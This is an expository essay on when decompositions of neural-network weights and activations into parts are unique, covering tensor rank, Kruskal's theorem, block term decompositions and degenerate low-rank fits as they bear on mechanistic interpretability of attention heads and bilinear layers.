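# When attention heads, bilinear layers and activation tensors can be decomposed in only one way

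## What is being decomposed, and what it means for the parts to be unique

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. A network's weights are numbers that are adjusted during training and then fixed, while its activations are computed afresh for every input. Both come in large arrays that make little sense entry by entry, so researchers first split them into simpler pieces. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes reverse engineering as a cycle in which researchers break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, test it, and go back if it fails. It also reports that the field has no settled way of dividing a network into parts. Neurons, attention heads and layers are the obvious candidates, but a single neuron or head often responds to several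 unrelated things, and some representations seem to span several layers.

Every later step in the cycle depends on how the network is split into parts. Suppose a researcher splits a weight matrix into ten parts and finds that part four detects negation. If another split into ten parts reproduces the same matrix exactly, and none of its parts involves negation, then the finding may be about the split rather than the network. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when the data and the stated assumptions allow only one value for it, and we can ask whether a network's parts are identifiable in the same sense.

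The number of rival explanations can be very large. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, the function that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every subnetwork, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each of these allowed 535.8 consistent readings of its neurons as logic gates. When they repeated the search over many small networks, none had exactly one such reading. These are toy networks, and the test is lenient because a subnetwork only has to give the right outputs. Requiring the parts to add up to the exact weights is much stricter, but a matrix can still be decomposed in more than one way.

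### Why a matrix has many splits

A rank-one matrix is a product a⊗b of two vectors, with the entry aᵢbⱼ in row i and column j. Every matrix M is a sum of such terms, and its rank R is the smallest number of terms that suffices. With the vectors a as the columns of a matrix A and the vectors b as the columns of B, the sum becomes M = ABᵀ. Now take any invertible R×R matrix C and insert CC⁻¹, which changes nothing:

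M = ABᵀ = A C C⁻¹ Bᵀ = (AC)(BC⁻ᵀ)ᵀ

Here C⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse. The columns of AC and BC⁻ᵀ are generally quite different from those of A and B, but their outer products still add up to M. Sidiropoulos, De Lathauwer and colleagues (2016) derive this identity in *Tensor Decomposition for Signal Processing and Machine Learning* and conclude that matrix factors are never unique without further constraints, except at rank one, where only their scale can change.

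A 2×2 case makes the trouble concrete. Let M have the rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). Then

M = (3, 1)⊗(1, 0) + (1, 3)⊗(0, 1)

M = (4, 4)⊗(½, ½) + (2, −2)⊗(½, −½)

and the matrix C with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) turns the upper split into the lower one. Think of M as a tiny layer that maps two inputs to two outputs. On the upper split the layer has one part per input: the first input adds three times itself to the first output and once itself to the second, and the other input does the reverse. On the lower split, one part takes the average of the inputs and adds four times that average to both outputs, while the other part takes half their difference and pushes the outputs apart. Both accounts are exactly right for every possible input. Neither watching the layer at work nor staring at M will decide between them.

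An added rule may leave only one split. If the vectors on each side must be orthogonal (at right angles), only the lower split remains. It is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which is unique as long as the singular values, here 4 and 2, differ. If all entries must be non-negative, the lower split is ruled out, but the upper one is still allowed, as are its mirror image (1, 0)⊗(3, 1) + (0, 1)⊗(1, 3) and a continuous range of others. Requiring as many zeros as possible also leaves a tie, since the upper split and its mirror image both have six non-zero entries.

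The parts found under a rule are therefore only as credible as the reason for believing that the network's own parts obey that rule. Ordinary training does not guarantee orthogonality. Sparsity is easier to justify, because any one concept is absent from most inputs. It is the rule behind sparse autoencoders, small auxiliary networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that classical guarantees of recovering such a dictionary require its directions to be close to orthogonal, and that language-model activations probably violate this condition. The paper advises researchers to present the features they find as one valid approximate decomposition.

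### What a third index changes

A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices. Each index is a mode, so a matrix is a tensor with two modes. A rank-one term with three modes, a⊗b⊗c, has the entries aᵢbⱼcₖ. The CP decomposition (short for canonical polyadic; chemists call it PARAFAC) writes a tensor T as a sum of as few rank-one terms as possible:

T = a₁⊗b₁⊗c₁ + … + a_R⊗b_R⊗c_R

The number of terms, R, is the tensor rank. Fixing the last index at k gives a matrix, called a slice of the tensor, which equals A Dₖ Bᵀ, where Dₖ is the diagonal matrix holding the k-th entry of each vector c. A CP decomposition therefore builds every slice from the same pairs of vectors, and only the weights on those pairs change from slice to slice.

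That shared structure can remove the freedom to choose C. Suppose a second slice behind M is built from the two terms of the upper split with strengths 2 and 5, so that its rows are (6, 5) and (2, 15). The terms of the lower split are multiples of (1, 1)⊗(1, 1) and (1, −1)⊗(1, −1). Every mixture of those has equal entries on its diagonal, so they cannot produce a slice with 6 and 15 on the diagonal. No other pair of rank-one terms fits both slices either, and this holds without assuming orthogonality or sparsity. If the strengths had both been 2, the second slice would have been twice the first and would not have ruled out any split of M. There are general conditions for how varied the vectors need to be, and Joseph Kruskal's is the best known.

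Tensor rank also differs from matrix rank in that R can exceed the length of a mode (Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel, 2025, *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks*). This suits neural networks because many interpretability researchers suspect that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, which is more than an SVD can give.

Not every tensor decomposition shares this advantage. The Tucker decomposition uses a small core tensor G and one factor matrix per mode:

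Tᵢⱼₖ = Σ Gₗₘₙ Uᵢₗ Vⱼₘ Wₖₙ, summed over l, m and n

In a Tucker decomposition, every column of U can combine with every column of V and W, and the core holds the strength of each combination. The factors are again not unique, because replacing U with UC and multiplying the core by C⁻¹ along its first mode leaves T unchanged. The same change can be made independently in each mode. A Tucker decomposition of the smallest possible size does determine the subspace that the columns of U span. It can therefore support the claim that a layer depends on its input only through a particular ten-dimensional subspace, but it cannot single out a direction within that subspace. The higher-order SVD, a common variant, selects one version by requiring orthogonality. The block term decomposition, a sum of small Tucker blocks, lies between CP and Tucker. Its blocks can be unique even though the vectors inside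 each block are not.

### Attention heads, bilinear layers and activation tensors

Most language models are transformers, which keep one vector for each token (a word or word fragment) and update these vectors layer by layer. An attention head is the component that moves information from one token's vector to another's. It has four weight matrices, for queries, keys, values and outputs, but *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that the head's output depends on them only through two products. These are the QK matrix, W_Qᵀ W_K, which determines which tokens the head attends to, and the OV matrix, W_O W_V, which determines what information it moves from them. With xᵢ for the vector of token i, the head computes the scores xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ, converts them into positive weights Aᵢⱼ that sum to one over j, and adds Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ to token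 i's vector.

In most of the small models that Elhage and colleagues studied, the token vectors have 768 entries and each head works in 64 dimensions, so both products are 768×768 matrices of rank at most 64. An invertible 64×64 matrix C can be inserted with its inverse between W_Qᵀ and W_K, as it was between A and Bᵀ, and the choice of its 4,096 entries doesn't affect what the head does. Such a change, which alters the weights but not the function, is called a weight symmetry. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues see little sense in interpreting single coordinates of queries, keys or values. The objection doesn't apply to the QK and OV matrices themselves, but splitting them further requires either an extra rule or a third mode.

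Stacking the matrices of many heads adds a third mode. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) lists stacked head projections and streams of activations among the transformer's naturally higher-order objects. A CP decomposition with few terms assumes that the heads share pairs of vectors and differ only in how strongly they weight each pair. This assumption is a substantive hypothesis about the model, and stacking the matrices doesn't guarantee that it holds.

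Between its attention layers a transformer has multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which multiply the vector by a matrix, apply a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiply by another matrix. The nonlinear function is what defeats the algebra. A bilinear layer does without it and multiplies two linear maps entry by entry:

f(x) = D((Lx)⊙(Rx))

*A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) shows that a bilinear layer can be expressed using only linear operations and a third-order tensor. Let lₕ and rₕ be the h-th rows of L and R, and dₕ the h-th column of D. The tensor is then the sum of the rank-one terms dₕ⊗lₕ⊗rₕ over all hidden neurons h, so the layer's weights already give one decomposition. A uniqueness theorem would establish whether it is the only one.

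The output along one chosen direction is a quadratic form xᵀQx, where Q is the interaction matrix for that direction. Q can be taken to be symmetric because the function depends only on the symmetrised tensor, the average over the order of the two input modes. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) splits Q into eigenvectors, one output direction at a time. The method requires the eigenvectors to be orthogonal, which is an added rule of the kind that selected one split of M. The paper also reports that bilinear layers do better in language modelling than standard MLPs with the common ReLU function, and slightly worse than SwiGLU, the gated layer prevalent in competitive models. Theorems about bilinear layers therefore apply directly only to models built with them.

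An activation tensor records a network's activations as it runs, so its entries depend on the inputs the researcher picked. Two of its modes are tokens and neurons, and the third might be the layer, the training checkpoint or the version of the prompt. Each CP term then has a profile over tokens, a profile over neurons, and a strength for each value of the third mode. Sharkey and colleagues raise a more basic concern about all methods of this family. These methods decompose activations, which are a mechanism's inputs and outputs, but the mechanism itself is in the weights and nonlinearities.

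### Three separate questions

A decomposition is unique if a single array, of either weights or recorded activations, determines its parts. The standard used here is essential uniqueness. Sidiropoulos and colleagues call a CP decomposition with R rank-one terms essentially unique when no other set of R rank-one terms adds up to the same tensor. Reordering the terms does not count as a difference, and neither does doubling one vector in a term while halving another. If a researcher fits more terms than the tensor's rank, uniqueness is no longer guaranteed unless the extra terms meet further conditions.

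A uniqueness result can be generic or apply to one given tensor. A generic result holds for all choices of the numbers except a set of measure zero, so vectors drawn at random from a continuous distribution satisfy it with probability one. A result for a given tensor states a condition that a researcher can check on the decomposition at hand. The stack with strengths 2 and 2 belongs to the exceptional set, so a random draw has probability zero of producing it, but a trained network might still contain it. Training is not a random draw, and it can leave duplicate neurons or heads that never switch on. A generic theorem is a good reason to expect uniqueness in a trained model, but the direct check is better evidence for a claim about one particular model.

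Even if a weight tensor has only one decomposition, another network with different weights may compute the same function. For example, a bilinear layer can compute x₁x₂ with one neuron, or with two as ¼(x₁+x₂)² − ¼(x₁−x₂)². The two layers give the same output for every input, but they have different parts. So if a researcher has shown only that the weights determine the parts, those parts may reflect how training happened to store the function.

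A part can be unique without being causal or meaningful. For example, a bilinear layer could contain a term whose vector l is orthogonal to every input the layer ever receives. That term might belong to the only possible decomposition of the weights, but deleting it would change nothing in practice. Testing whether the network uses a part requires interventions. For features from sparse autoencoders, Barez and colleagues list three tests, which also apply to other kinds of part: whether removing the feature removes the behaviour, whether activating it alone produces the behaviour, and whether its effects match the concept the researcher has attached to it and no other.

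Some would go further and drop the demand for uniqueness altogether. Méloux and colleagues take seriously the view that an explanation is good enough if it predicts the network's behaviour or lets an engineer change it, even if rival explanations exist. They point out that physicists accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different entities but predict the same experimental results. This position seems reasonable for steering a model. It is much harder to accept for someone who wants to report whether a model contains a mechanism for deception, because a different split of the same weights could reverse the report.

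## Theorems on when a tensor has only one decomposition into rank-one terms

The oldest uniqueness theorem for tensors also gives a method for finding the decomposition. A CP decomposition has three factor matrices, A, B and C, with columns a₁, …, a_R, b₁, …, b_R and c₁, …, c_R. If the columns of A and the columns of B are each linearly independent, and no two columns of C are proportional, then the tensor has rank R and its decomposition is essentially unique. *On the Uniqueness of the Canonical Polyadic Decomposition of Third-Order Tensors* (Domanov and De Lathauwer, 2013) traces the result to Richard Harshman, who credited Robert Jennrich with an earlier version that also required the columns of C to be linearly independent.

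### Finding the parts from two slices

Every slice of the tensor has the form A Dₖ Bᵀ, with the same A and B throughout. Suppose first that A and B are square. Mix the slices with random coefficients to get a matrix S = A D Bᵀ, then mix them again with fresh coefficients to get S′ = A D′ Bᵀ. Now

S′S⁻¹ = A D′ Bᵀ B⁻ᵀ D⁻¹ A⁻¹ = A (D′D⁻¹) A⁻¹

The matrix B cancels, leaving an eigenvalue decomposition of S′S⁻¹. The eigenvectors are the a's, and each term's eigenvalue is the ratio of its strengths in the two mixtures. Because no two c's are proportional, random coefficients make all these ratios different with probability one. The same calculation on the transposed mixtures gives the b's with the same eigenvalues, so we can match each b to its a. Solving a system of linear equations then gives the c's.

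The calculation also proves uniqueness, because S′S⁻¹ depends only on the tensor and a matrix with distinct eigenvalues has only one set of eigenvectors, up to scale. If the vectors have more than R entries, a pseudo-inverse replaces the inverse. Koiran (2024), in *An Efficient Uniqueness Theorem for Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition*, points out that the method's usual name, "Jennrich's algorithm", is historically doubtful, since the algorithm Harshman attributed to Jennrich did not use diagonalisation.

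A small case shows what the second slice contributes. Let v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (1, 1), and build two slices from them:

Q₁ = v₁v₁ᵀ + v₂v₂ᵀ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]]

Q₂ = v₁v₁ᵀ + 2v₂v₂ᵀ = [[3, 2], [2, 2]]

The eigenvectors of Q₁ are about (0.85, 0.53) and (−0.53, 0.85). Neither of them is v₁ or v₂, and they could not both be, because a symmetric matrix with distinct eigenvalues has orthogonal eigenvectors and v₁ and v₂ are 45 degrees apart. Q₂ on its own gives yet another orthogonal pair, about (0.79, 0.62) and (−0.62, 0.79). Together the slices give

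Q₂Q₁⁻¹ = [[1, 1], [0, 2]]

whose eigenvectors are exactly v₁, with eigenvalue 1, and v₂, with eigenvalue 2. These eigenvalues are the ratios of the strengths, 1/1 and 2/1. Equal strengths in Q₂ would have made the two eigenvalues equal, and every vector would then have been an eigenvector.

The method cannot handle a layer that stores more parts than the length of the shorter of its first two modes, because R independent vectors need at least R dimensions.

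### Kruskal's theorem

Joseph Kruskal removed this limit in 1977 by replacing independence with a graded measure. The k-rank of a matrix is the largest k such that every set of k columns is linearly independent. It can be smaller than the ordinary rank, which only requires that some set of that size be independent. For example, the columns (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) have rank 3, but their k-rank is 2, because the first three lie in a plane. Kruskal proved that if

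k_A + k_B + k_C ≥ 2R + 2

then the tensor has rank R and the decomposition is essentially unique. A researcher who has found R terms by any method whatever can put them to this test. If they pass, there is no rival with R terms and no shorter decomposition either. The second guarantee is worth having, since computing the rank of an arbitrary tensor is NP-hard, meaning that nobody expects an efficient general method. The Jennrich–Harshman theorem is the special case k_A = k_B = R and k_C ≥ 2.

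In an n×n×n tensor no k-rank exceeds n, so the inequality requires 3n ≥ 2R + 2, and the theorem covers at most ⌊3n/2⌋ − 1 terms. For n = 768, the limit is 1,151 terms. Vectors drawn at random have the largest k-ranks their dimensions allow, so almost every decomposition within the limit satisfies the inequality. The limit is much tighter when one mode is short. A stack of p slices of size n×n, with p ≤ n, has k_C ≤ p, so the theorem covers at most n + ⌊p/2⌋ − 1 terms. For twelve slices of size 768×768, the limit is 773, only five more than the Jennrich–Harshman theorem allows.

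Several proofs rest on one observation. Mixing the slices with coefficients x gives the matrix

(x·c₁) a₁⊗b₁ + … + (x·c_R) a_R⊗b_R

and a term vanishes from it whenever x is orthogonal to that term's c. Anyone can compute the rank of the mixture without knowing a decomposition, so drops in rank show where terms vanish. Landsberg (2009), in *Kruskal's theorem*, built a two-page proof on such rank counts.

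The following case is small enough to prove in full. Take R = 4, let the a's be the four standard basis vectors in four dimensions, and let the b's and the c's both be (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1). The k-ranks are 4, 3 and 3, which add up to the required 10. As long as at most one term vanishes, the mixture has rank 3. It has rank 2 when x is orthogonal to two of the c's, and it never has rank 1, because only x = 0 is orthogonal to three of them. Up to scale, exactly six choices of x give rank 2:

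(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1), (1, −1, 0), (1, 0, −1), (0, 1, −1)

Now suppose there is a rival decomposition with four terms. For any two of the rival c's there is an x orthogonal to both. At most two rival terms survive in that mixture, so its rank is at most 2 and x must be on the list. No x on the list can be orthogonal to three rival c's, since the rank would then be at most 1. The six pairs of rival c's therefore correspond one-to-one to the six x's, and every rival c is orthogonal to three of them. Only four planes contain three of the six x's, and the directions perpendicular to those planes are the original c's. The a's and b's follow from the rank-2 mixtures. When terms 1 and 2 vanish, the columns of the mixture span the same plane as a₃ and a₄; when terms 1 and 4 vanish, they span the plane of a₂ and a₃. These two planes share only the direction of a₃, and the rows determine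 b₃ in the same way.

*An Algorithmic Proof of Kruskal's Tensor Decomposition Theorem* (Bhargava, Schulman and Sivan) turns this idea into a procedure for tensors of any size. It searches for the mixtures of lowest rank and reconstructs the planes from them. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the tensor when the smallest k-rank is bounded, but grows exponentially with that k-rank. It is not known whether any polynomial-time method works for every tensor that meets Kruskal's condition. *Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions* (Taveira Blomenhofer and Lovitz, 2026) shows that computing the dimension of the set of low-rank mixtures is NP-hard for such tensors, which gives some reason to doubt that such a method exists.

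In *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition*, Rhodes (2013) projects out enough of the vectors that the remaining terms satisfy the Jennrich–Harshman conditions in two modes, then argues by induction on the number of terms.

For a tensor with m modes the condition becomes

k₁ + k₂ + … + k_m ≥ 2R + m − 1

Researchers can often prove uniqueness for more terms by merging modes until three are left and applying the three-mode theorem. With five modes of length n, the direct inequality covers at most about 5n/2 terms. Merging the modes into groups of lengths n², n² and n allows up to n² terms for almost all choices of the vectors. Chiantini, Ottaviani and Vannieuwenhoven (2016), in *Effective criteria for specific identifiability of tensors and forms*, proved that this merged test succeeds for almost every decomposition within its range.

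### How uniqueness fails

The simplest failure needs only two terms with a vector in common:

a⊗b₁⊗c₁ + a⊗b₂⊗c₂ = a⊗(b₁⊗c₁ + b₂⊗c₂)

The bracket, b₁⊗c₁ + b₂⊗c₂, is a matrix of rank 2, so it can be written as a sum of two rank-one terms in infinitely many ways. For instance, it equals ½(b₁+b₂)⊗(c₁+c₂) + ½(b₁−b₂)⊗(c₁−c₂). Replacing b₁ by cos θ b₁ + sin θ b₂ and b₂ by −sin θ b₁ + cos θ b₂, and making the same change to the c's, also gives the same tensor for every angle θ. Only a, the plane spanned by the b's, the plane spanned by the c's and the matrix in the bracket are fixed.

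Adding more terms to the tensor does not restore uniqueness, because we can still replace the two terms that share a factor with a different pair that has the same sum, leaving the rest unchanged. Landsberg concludes that every k-rank must be at least 2 in any unique decomposition. A lemma of Rhodes covers the case where the b's and the c's are each independent across all terms, but some of the a's coincide up to scale. The tensor then determines the spans of the b's and c's in each group of terms with a common a, and it completely determines any term that shares its a with no other. Under these conditions, a duplicated direction in a network would make the terms that share it ambiguous but leave the others uniquely determined.

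Shared vectors are a special case of a more general obstruction. Suppose that some mixture of at least two of the matrices aᵣ⊗bᵣ collapses to a single rank-one matrix:

d₁ a₁⊗b₁ + d₂ a₂⊗b₂ + … = a′⊗b′, with d₁ and d₂ not zero

Solving this equation for a₁⊗b₁ and substituting the result into the decomposition replaces the term containing a₁⊗b₁ with one containing a′⊗b′ and changes the c's of the other terms. This gives a different decomposition that also has R terms. A decomposition can therefore be unique only if no such collapse occurs for any pair of modes, as Domanov and De Lathauwer report. When the c's are linearly independent, the decomposition is unique if and only if no such collapse occurs for A and B.

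Kruskal's inequality is both necessary and sufficient for uniqueness when a decomposition has two or three terms, but many decompositions with more terms violate it and are still unique. Even so, lowering the total it requires by one would make the theorem false. Lovitz and Petrov (2021) recount in *A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* that Harm Derksen found decompositions that miss the inequality by one and are not unique. Proving uniqueness for more decompositions requires more detailed information about the vectors than the three k-ranks.

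### Finer conditions

The 2×2 minors, which are the determinants of all 2×2 submatrices, provide such information, because a matrix has rank at most one exactly when all of them are zero. Each minor of the mixture d₁ a₁⊗b₁ + … + d_R a_R⊗b_R is a sum over pairs of terms r and s, where each pair contributes dᵣdₛ times a minor of (aᵣ, aₛ) times a minor of (bᵣ, bₛ). For each pair, these products of minors form one long column. If the R(R−1)/2 columns are linearly independent, the minors of the mixture are all zero only when every dᵣdₛ is zero, so no mixture with two or more nonzero coefficients has rank one. If the c's are also linearly independent, computing the rank of the matrix made of these columns is then enough to prove uniqueness.

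For a 10×10×100 tensor built from random vectors, Kruskal's inequality guarantees uniqueness for up to 18 terms, and the test with minors does so for up to 64. A theorem from algebraic geometry reaches 81 terms for the same shape, but only in the generic sense.

In Part II of the same work, also from 2013, Domanov and De Lathauwer treat tensors in which none of the three sets of vectors is independent. They use larger minors to show first that one factor matrix is unique, and then that the other two are. The first result is useful on its own because, when only the c's are unique, a researcher can still interpret how the terms vary along the third mode.

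Lovitz and Petrov replace k-ranks by the ordinary ranks of subsets. Their condition for three modes is that every set S of two or more terms satisfies

d_A(S) + d_B(S) + d_C(S) ≥ 2|S| + 2

where |S| is the number of terms in S and d_A(S) is the dimension that their a's span, and likewise for B and C. Take four terms with independent a's. Let b₁, b₂ and b₃ lie in a plane that b₄ is not in, let c₂, c₃ and c₄ lie in a plane that c₁ is not in, and let no two b's and no two c's be proportional. The k-ranks are 4, 2 and 2, two short of Kruskal's 10. But no three terms are deficient in both modes at once, every subset passes, and the decomposition is unique. Kruskal's inequality penalises each mode for its worst subset, even when the worst subsets involve different terms.

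The proof uses what Lovitz and Petrov call a splitting theorem. A set of rank-one tensors splits if it can be divided into two groups whose spans meet only at zero. They prove that a set splits whenever the dimension of its span is at most the sum of d_j − 1 over all modes j, where d_j is the dimension of the span of its vectors in mode j. Given two decompositions of the same tensor, the terms of one and the negated terms of the other form a set that sums to zero. If this set splits, each group must also sum to zero, and the argument can be repeated on each group. The process ends with pairs, each containing a term from the first decomposition and the negative of the same term from the second.

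Koiran improves on Kruskal's theorem for tensors with few slices, where interpretability researchers may need it most. His theorem covers n×n×p tensors with up to 4n/3 terms when p is at least 4, and it comes with an efficient algorithm. For four slices of size 768×768, it allows 1,024 terms, while Kruskal's inequality allows 769. Koiran extends the Jennrich–Harshman method. When the number of terms R is at most n, the matrices T₁⁻¹Tₖ, formed from the slices Tₖ, commute and so have common eigenvectors. With more than n terms they no longer commute, so Koiran looks for larger R×R matrices that do commute and that contain the T₁⁻¹Tₖ as their upper left corners. If the commutators of the original matrices have high enough rank, this extension is essentially unique, and applying the Jennrich–Harshman method to the larger matrices gives the terms. One of the rank conditions requires a space of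 dimension 3(R−n) inside an n-dimensional space, so R can be at most 4n/3. A later algorithm by Kothari, Moitra and Wein approaches 2n terms, but Koiran notes that it needs at least 18 slices.

### Counting dimensions

Almost all tensors have unique decompositions even at ranks far above these limits. An I×J×K tensor has IJK entries, and a rank-one term has I + J + K − 2 free parameters, since two of its three vectors' scales are redundant. If R terms have more parameters than the tensor has entries, there are infinitely many decompositions. If they have fewer, one expects only finitely many, and usually just one. For an n×n×n tensor, the two counts are equal at R = n³/(3n−2), roughly n²/3, whereas Kruskal's limit grows only in proportion to n.

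Proving this expectation requires algebraic geometry, because the parameter count can mislead. Five rank-one terms in a 4×4×3 tensor have 45 parameters, fewer than its 48 entries, but the decomposition is not unique. The sums of five such terms form a space of lower dimension than the parameter count predicts, which geometers call a defect. *Bronowski's conjecture and the identifiability of projective varieties* (2022) reduces the question of uniqueness to that of defects for a wide class of cases.

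*An algorithm for generic and low-rank specific identifiability of complex tensors* (Chiantini, Ottaviani and Vannieuwenhoven, 2014) checked the prediction by computer for every shape with at most 15,000 entries. Generic uniqueness held for every R below the rank of a generic tensor of that shape, apart from a short list of exceptions including the 4×4×3 case, six terms in a 4×4×4 tensor, eight terms in a 6×6×3 tensor, and shapes with one mode much longer than the others. For a 24×24×24 tensor, the result covers up to 197 terms, compared with 35 for Kruskal's inequality.

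For larger cubes, decompositions are generically unique up to ⌊n³/(3n−2)⌋ − n terms, by a formula that goes back to Volker Strassen. At n = 768 this limit is 196,010, about 170 times Kruskal's 1,151. These theorems concern complex tensors, but they also apply to random real vectors, because a polynomial condition that fails for every real choice would fail for every complex choice too. Having too many terms is therefore seldom the reason for ambiguity in a large three-mode tensor whose modes are all long. Coincidences among the vectors are a more likely reason, and so is noise, which exact theorems don't account for.

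### Parts that are not rank-one

A mechanism in a network need not have rank one. If several terms share a vector a, the natural part is the whole block a⊗E, where E is a matrix of some rank L. The block term decomposition in its simplest form writes a tensor as

T = a₁⊗E₁ + … + a_R⊗E_R, with Eᵣ = BᵣCᵣᵀ of rank Lᵣ

Lieven De Lathauwer showed that such blocks are unique if no two a's are proportional, the columns of all the Bᵣ together are linearly independent, and so are the columns of all the Cᵣ together. The matrices Bᵣ and Cᵣ within a block are still not unique, because replacing them with BᵣF and CᵣF⁻ᵀ, for any invertible matrix F, leaves Eᵣ unchanged. *Higher-Order Block Term Decomposition for Spatially Folded fMRI Data* (2016) states the same condition and extends it to four modes.

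The Jennrich–Harshman calculation explains why this works. For the tensor a₁⊗(b₁⊗c₁ + b₂⊗c₂) + a₂⊗b₃⊗c₃, with slices taken along the first mode, the product S′S⁻¹ has one eigenvalue twice, and the matching eigenspace is the plane spanned by b₁ and b₂. The calculation determines this plane uniquely, but not the individual directions within it. A repeated eigenvalue is therefore an obstacle when the aim is to find rank-one parts, but here its multiplicity gives the size of the block, so a researcher does not have to choose the block sizes in advance. Under De Lathauwer's conditions, no other set of blocks with the same total rank fits the tensor, even if the number of blocks differs.

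*On uniqueness and computation of the decomposition of a tensor* (Domanov and De Lathauwer, 2018) proves uniqueness for considerably more blocks. It shows that I slices of size J×K generically have a unique decomposition into R blocks of rank L if R is at most I and at most (J−L)(K−L). For 768×768 slices and blocks of rank 64, the condition of independent columns allows only 12 blocks, since 12 × 64 = 768. An older generic theorem allows 22 if there are at least that many slices. The newer theorem allows as many blocks as there are slices, up to 495,616. It doesn't provide an algorithm, but other theorems in the paper give conditions under which an eigenvalue calculation finds the blocks. For an 8×8×50 tensor with one block of rank 2 and the rest of rank 1, earlier methods could compute up to 7 terms, and the paper's methods can compute up to 39.

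Unique blocks support a different kind of claim from unique vectors. If a stack of weight matrices has a unique block with a rank-3 matrix E, a researcher can say that the network stores this particular map from three input dimensions to three output dimensions, and that the map varies across the stack with the profile a. Sidiropoulos and colleagues consider unique blocks a greater advantage of tensors than unique rank-one terms, because the assumption that components have rank one itself needs justifying.

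### From a theorem to one set of weights

Comparing the number of terms in a trained layer with a generic bound does not prove that the terms are unique. Chiantini and colleagues describe this procedure as a naive Monte Carlo algorithm. It does not use the vectors themselves, so it wrongly returns "unique" for a⊗a⊗a + b⊗b⊗a, where the two terms share their third vector.

Training ends in floating-point numbers with some randomness in them, so an exact coincidence is probably very unlikely, but a unique decomposition may still be sensitive to tiny changes. Chiantini and colleagues note that where generic uniqueness holds, every tensor with a non-unique decomposition has tensors with unique ones arbitrarily close to it. Two neurons whose vectors differ only in the sixth decimal place may thus have a unique decomposition whose parts depend on that decimal place. Theorems on noise address how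 far a small disturbance can move the parts.

Certifying a particular decomposition therefore means testing its own vectors. Ordinary rank takes one routine calculation, but k-rank is much harder to check. Confirming directly that forty vectors have a k-rank of 20 means examining every set of twenty, and there are about 138 billion of them. For 1,151 vectors in 768 dimensions, the number of sets has more than 300 digits. Lovitz and Petrov's condition is no easier to check, since it also involves all subsets of terms.

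A single rank calculation can confirm that the vectors in one mode are linearly independent, in which case their k-rank equals R. The Jennrich–Harshman conditions need two such calculations and a comparison of pairs. The test with 2×2 minors needs the rank calculation for the c's and one other, larger one. Koiran's conditions need the ranks of a few commutators. All of these checks are practical for tensors of moderate size, and passing one proves, up to rounding error, that the decomposition at hand is unique.

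Over a wide range of ranks above the reach of these tests but below the generic bounds, almost every decomposition is unique, but it is hard to certify that a given one is. Chiantini and colleagues needed a separate geometric argument to prove uniqueness for one specific 5×5×5 tensor with seven terms, just above Kruskal's limit of six and below the generic limit of nine. Their method requires checking that the tensor is not a singular point of the set of tensors of that rank, and the equations that would settle this are available only for fairly small ranks.

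## Theorems on noisy tensors and on approximations that do not settle

The uniqueness theorems above assume that a tensor equals the sum of its terms exactly. A bilinear layer's weight tensor does equal the sum of its neurons' terms, but a researcher who wants fewer parts than neurons has to accept some error, as does anyone who fits a CP decomposition to stacked attention matrices or recorded activations. The result is a fit, a set of R rank-one terms whose sum is close to the tensor. The distance between the sum and the tensor is the Frobenius norm of their difference, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

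By the Eckart–Young theorem, the first R terms of a matrix's SVD are a best rank-R approximation of the matrix. Tensors with three or more modes may have no best rank-R approximation, so the theorem does not extend to them.

### Fits that never settle

Take two linearly independent vectors a and b, and let

A = a⊗a⊗b + a⊗b⊗a + b⊗a⊗a

Now consider a sum of only two terms:

Aₙ = n(a + b/n)⊗(a + b/n)⊗(a + b/n) − n a⊗a⊗a

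Multiplying out the first product gives n a⊗a⊗a, which cancels, then A, and then a remainder:

Aₙ = A + (1/n)(a⊗b⊗b + b⊗a⊗b + b⊗b⊗a) + (1/n²) b⊗b⊗b

The remainder vanishes as n grows, so two terms can come as close to A as we like. They can never reach it. With a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), the slices of A along the last mode are S = [[0, 1], [1, 0]] and S′ = [[1, 0], [0, 0]], and

S′S⁻¹ = [[0, 1], [0, 0]]

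If A had a decomposition into two terms, then by the Jennrich–Harshman calculation this matrix would have two independent eigenvectors, but it has only one. For Aₙ the same calculation gives the matrix [[0, 1], [0, 1/n]], which has eigenvectors a and a + b/n, and the second approaches the first as n grows.

At n = 100 the error is 1% of the norm of A, while each of the two terms is about 58 times as large as A. A researcher who saw two components that are almost identical but opposite in sign might report a pair of mechanisms that suppress each other. But both components lie almost exactly along a⊗a⊗a, which does not occur in A. Running the optimiser for longer would make them even larger.

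Chemists and psychometricians found in practice that the terms of a fit can grow without limit while nearly cancelling, and that the fit then never reaches a best approximation. They called this degeneracy. De Silva and Lim show in *Tensor rank and the ill-posedness of the best low-rank approximation problem* that it always occurs when tensors of rank at most R converge to a tensor of higher rank. If the terms stayed bounded, some subsequence of them would converge, and the limit would have rank at most R. So some term must diverge, and at least one other must diverge with it to keep the sum finite.

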